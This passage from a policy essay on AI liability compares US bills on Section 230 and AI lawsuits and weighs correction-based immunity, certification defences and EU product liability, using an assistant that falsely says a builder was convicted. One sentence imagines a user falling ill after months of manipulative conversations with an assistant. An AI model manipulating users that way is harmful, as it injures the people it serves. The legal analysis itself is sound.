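|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Remove Section 230 from claims involving generative AI | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Let people sue over defective AI systems | Introduced, not law |
| Graham and Durbin's bill | Repeal Section 230 after two years | Introduced, not law |
| RISE Act | Protect some AI developers that publish safety information | Introduced, not law |
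| House liability bill | Make it easier to sue AI developers | Draft |
| Senate duty-of-care bill | Impose a duty of care and override state AI laws | Draft |
| Child-safety bills | Add protections for minors, including from chatbots | Competing House and Senate versions |

Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities don't guarantee any particular outcome for Section 230, since both Democrats and Republicans have sponsored bills to narrow or repeal it.

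### Protect companies that correct errors or meet standards

Miers proposes a new immunity designed for generative AI. One possible condition is that companies correct false statements promptly after a complaint. Copyright law already gives hosts similar conditional protection for material that users upload.

Under such a rule, the builder would send the certificate to the company, which would have to stop the assistant from repeating the claim. If the company did so within a set time, it would not owe damages for the original error. This would give companies more reason to correct errors than a general warning at the bottom of the screen does. It would also spare a company from ruin over a mistake it could not reasonably have predicted.

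But people can complain only about statements they know about. The builder lost the first €8,000 before hearing about the accusation, and full immunity would leave that loss uncompensated. A company that no longer had to pay for first mistakes would also have less reason to prevent them.

The Uniform Correction or Clarification of Defamation Act, a 1993 model statute that a few states have adopted in some form, offers American legislators a compromise. If a publisher corrects a false statement in time, the claimant can still recover provable financial losses but not, for example, damages for humiliation. Applied to assistants, this rule would let the builder claim the first €8,000 while protecting the company from an unpredictable award on top.

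Companies would also need some protection against dishonest complaints, because a company that wanted to avoid trouble might stop its assistant from mentioning even a real conviction. The rule should therefore require the person complaining to provide evidence, such as the certificate, and let the company keep a statement it can support.

Another proposal would protect companies that meet safety standards in advance. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their products at work. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail. The professional would remain responsible for checking the output. The bill would not affect the kitchen dispute, because the user is an ordinary consumer.

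An early version of California's bill SB 813 would similarly have given developers a defence in injury cases if an approved private body had certified their models. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version, which Lau and colleagues describe as a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators.

Certification gives companies a clear reason to invest in safety before anyone is hurt. But a standard soon becomes outdated when models change every few months, and a certified assistant can still falsely state that someone was convicted of a crime. It would be safer to let courts consider certification as evidence that a company was careful than to make it a complete defence.

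### Which remedies can be combined?

Classifying each function separately for liability complements safety duties that cover the whole product, because a court has to decide who supplied a particular sentence, while a regulator has to understand how search, memory and payments work together. The DSA already treats liability and duties as separate questions.

Product liability can be added to this to cover injuries, damaged property and lost personal data. Someone who fell ill after months of manipulative conversations could then claim without proving who wrote each message. Defamation law would deal with the harm to the builder's reputation and contract law with the missing deposit, so the builder would not have to show that the whole assistant was unsafe.

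A rule that protects companies once they make a correction conflicts with product liability law if it covers the same harm, because product liability law compensates an injured person whether or not anyone complained first. Reed Smith explains that EU member states generally can't make the product liability directive's rules stricter or more lenient, so a country could not excuse an AI company from paying for a covered injury on the grounds that it later fixed the fault. The country could still adopt a correction rule for defamation, which the directive does not cover.

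A new category can coexist with duties that apply to the whole product, but companies might then have to assess the same risk twice for different regulators. Legislators could avoid this by accepting one assessment for both laws, as they did with the AI Act and the DSA. The new category would then matter mostly for small companion apps and other services that the DSA's strictest duties do not cover.

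Repealing Section 230 is the hardest proposal to reconcile with the others. Section 230 is the only American law that explicitly distinguishes a user's words from the company's, and repeal would remove that explicit distinction unless Congress passed a replacement first. A narrower amendment could keep the protection for uploaded files and links while confirming that a company has no protection for accusations its own model adds.

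The Senate draft would create a different conflict by overriding state AI laws. Depending on its final wording, these might include California's rules on companion chatbots and a state law, in force since January 2026, that stops companies from defending a lawsuit by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The builder's defamation claim also rests on state law, but on general law that applies to newspapers and individuals as well. If Congress wants national AI rules that leave that claim intact, it will have to preserve the claim explicitly in the text.
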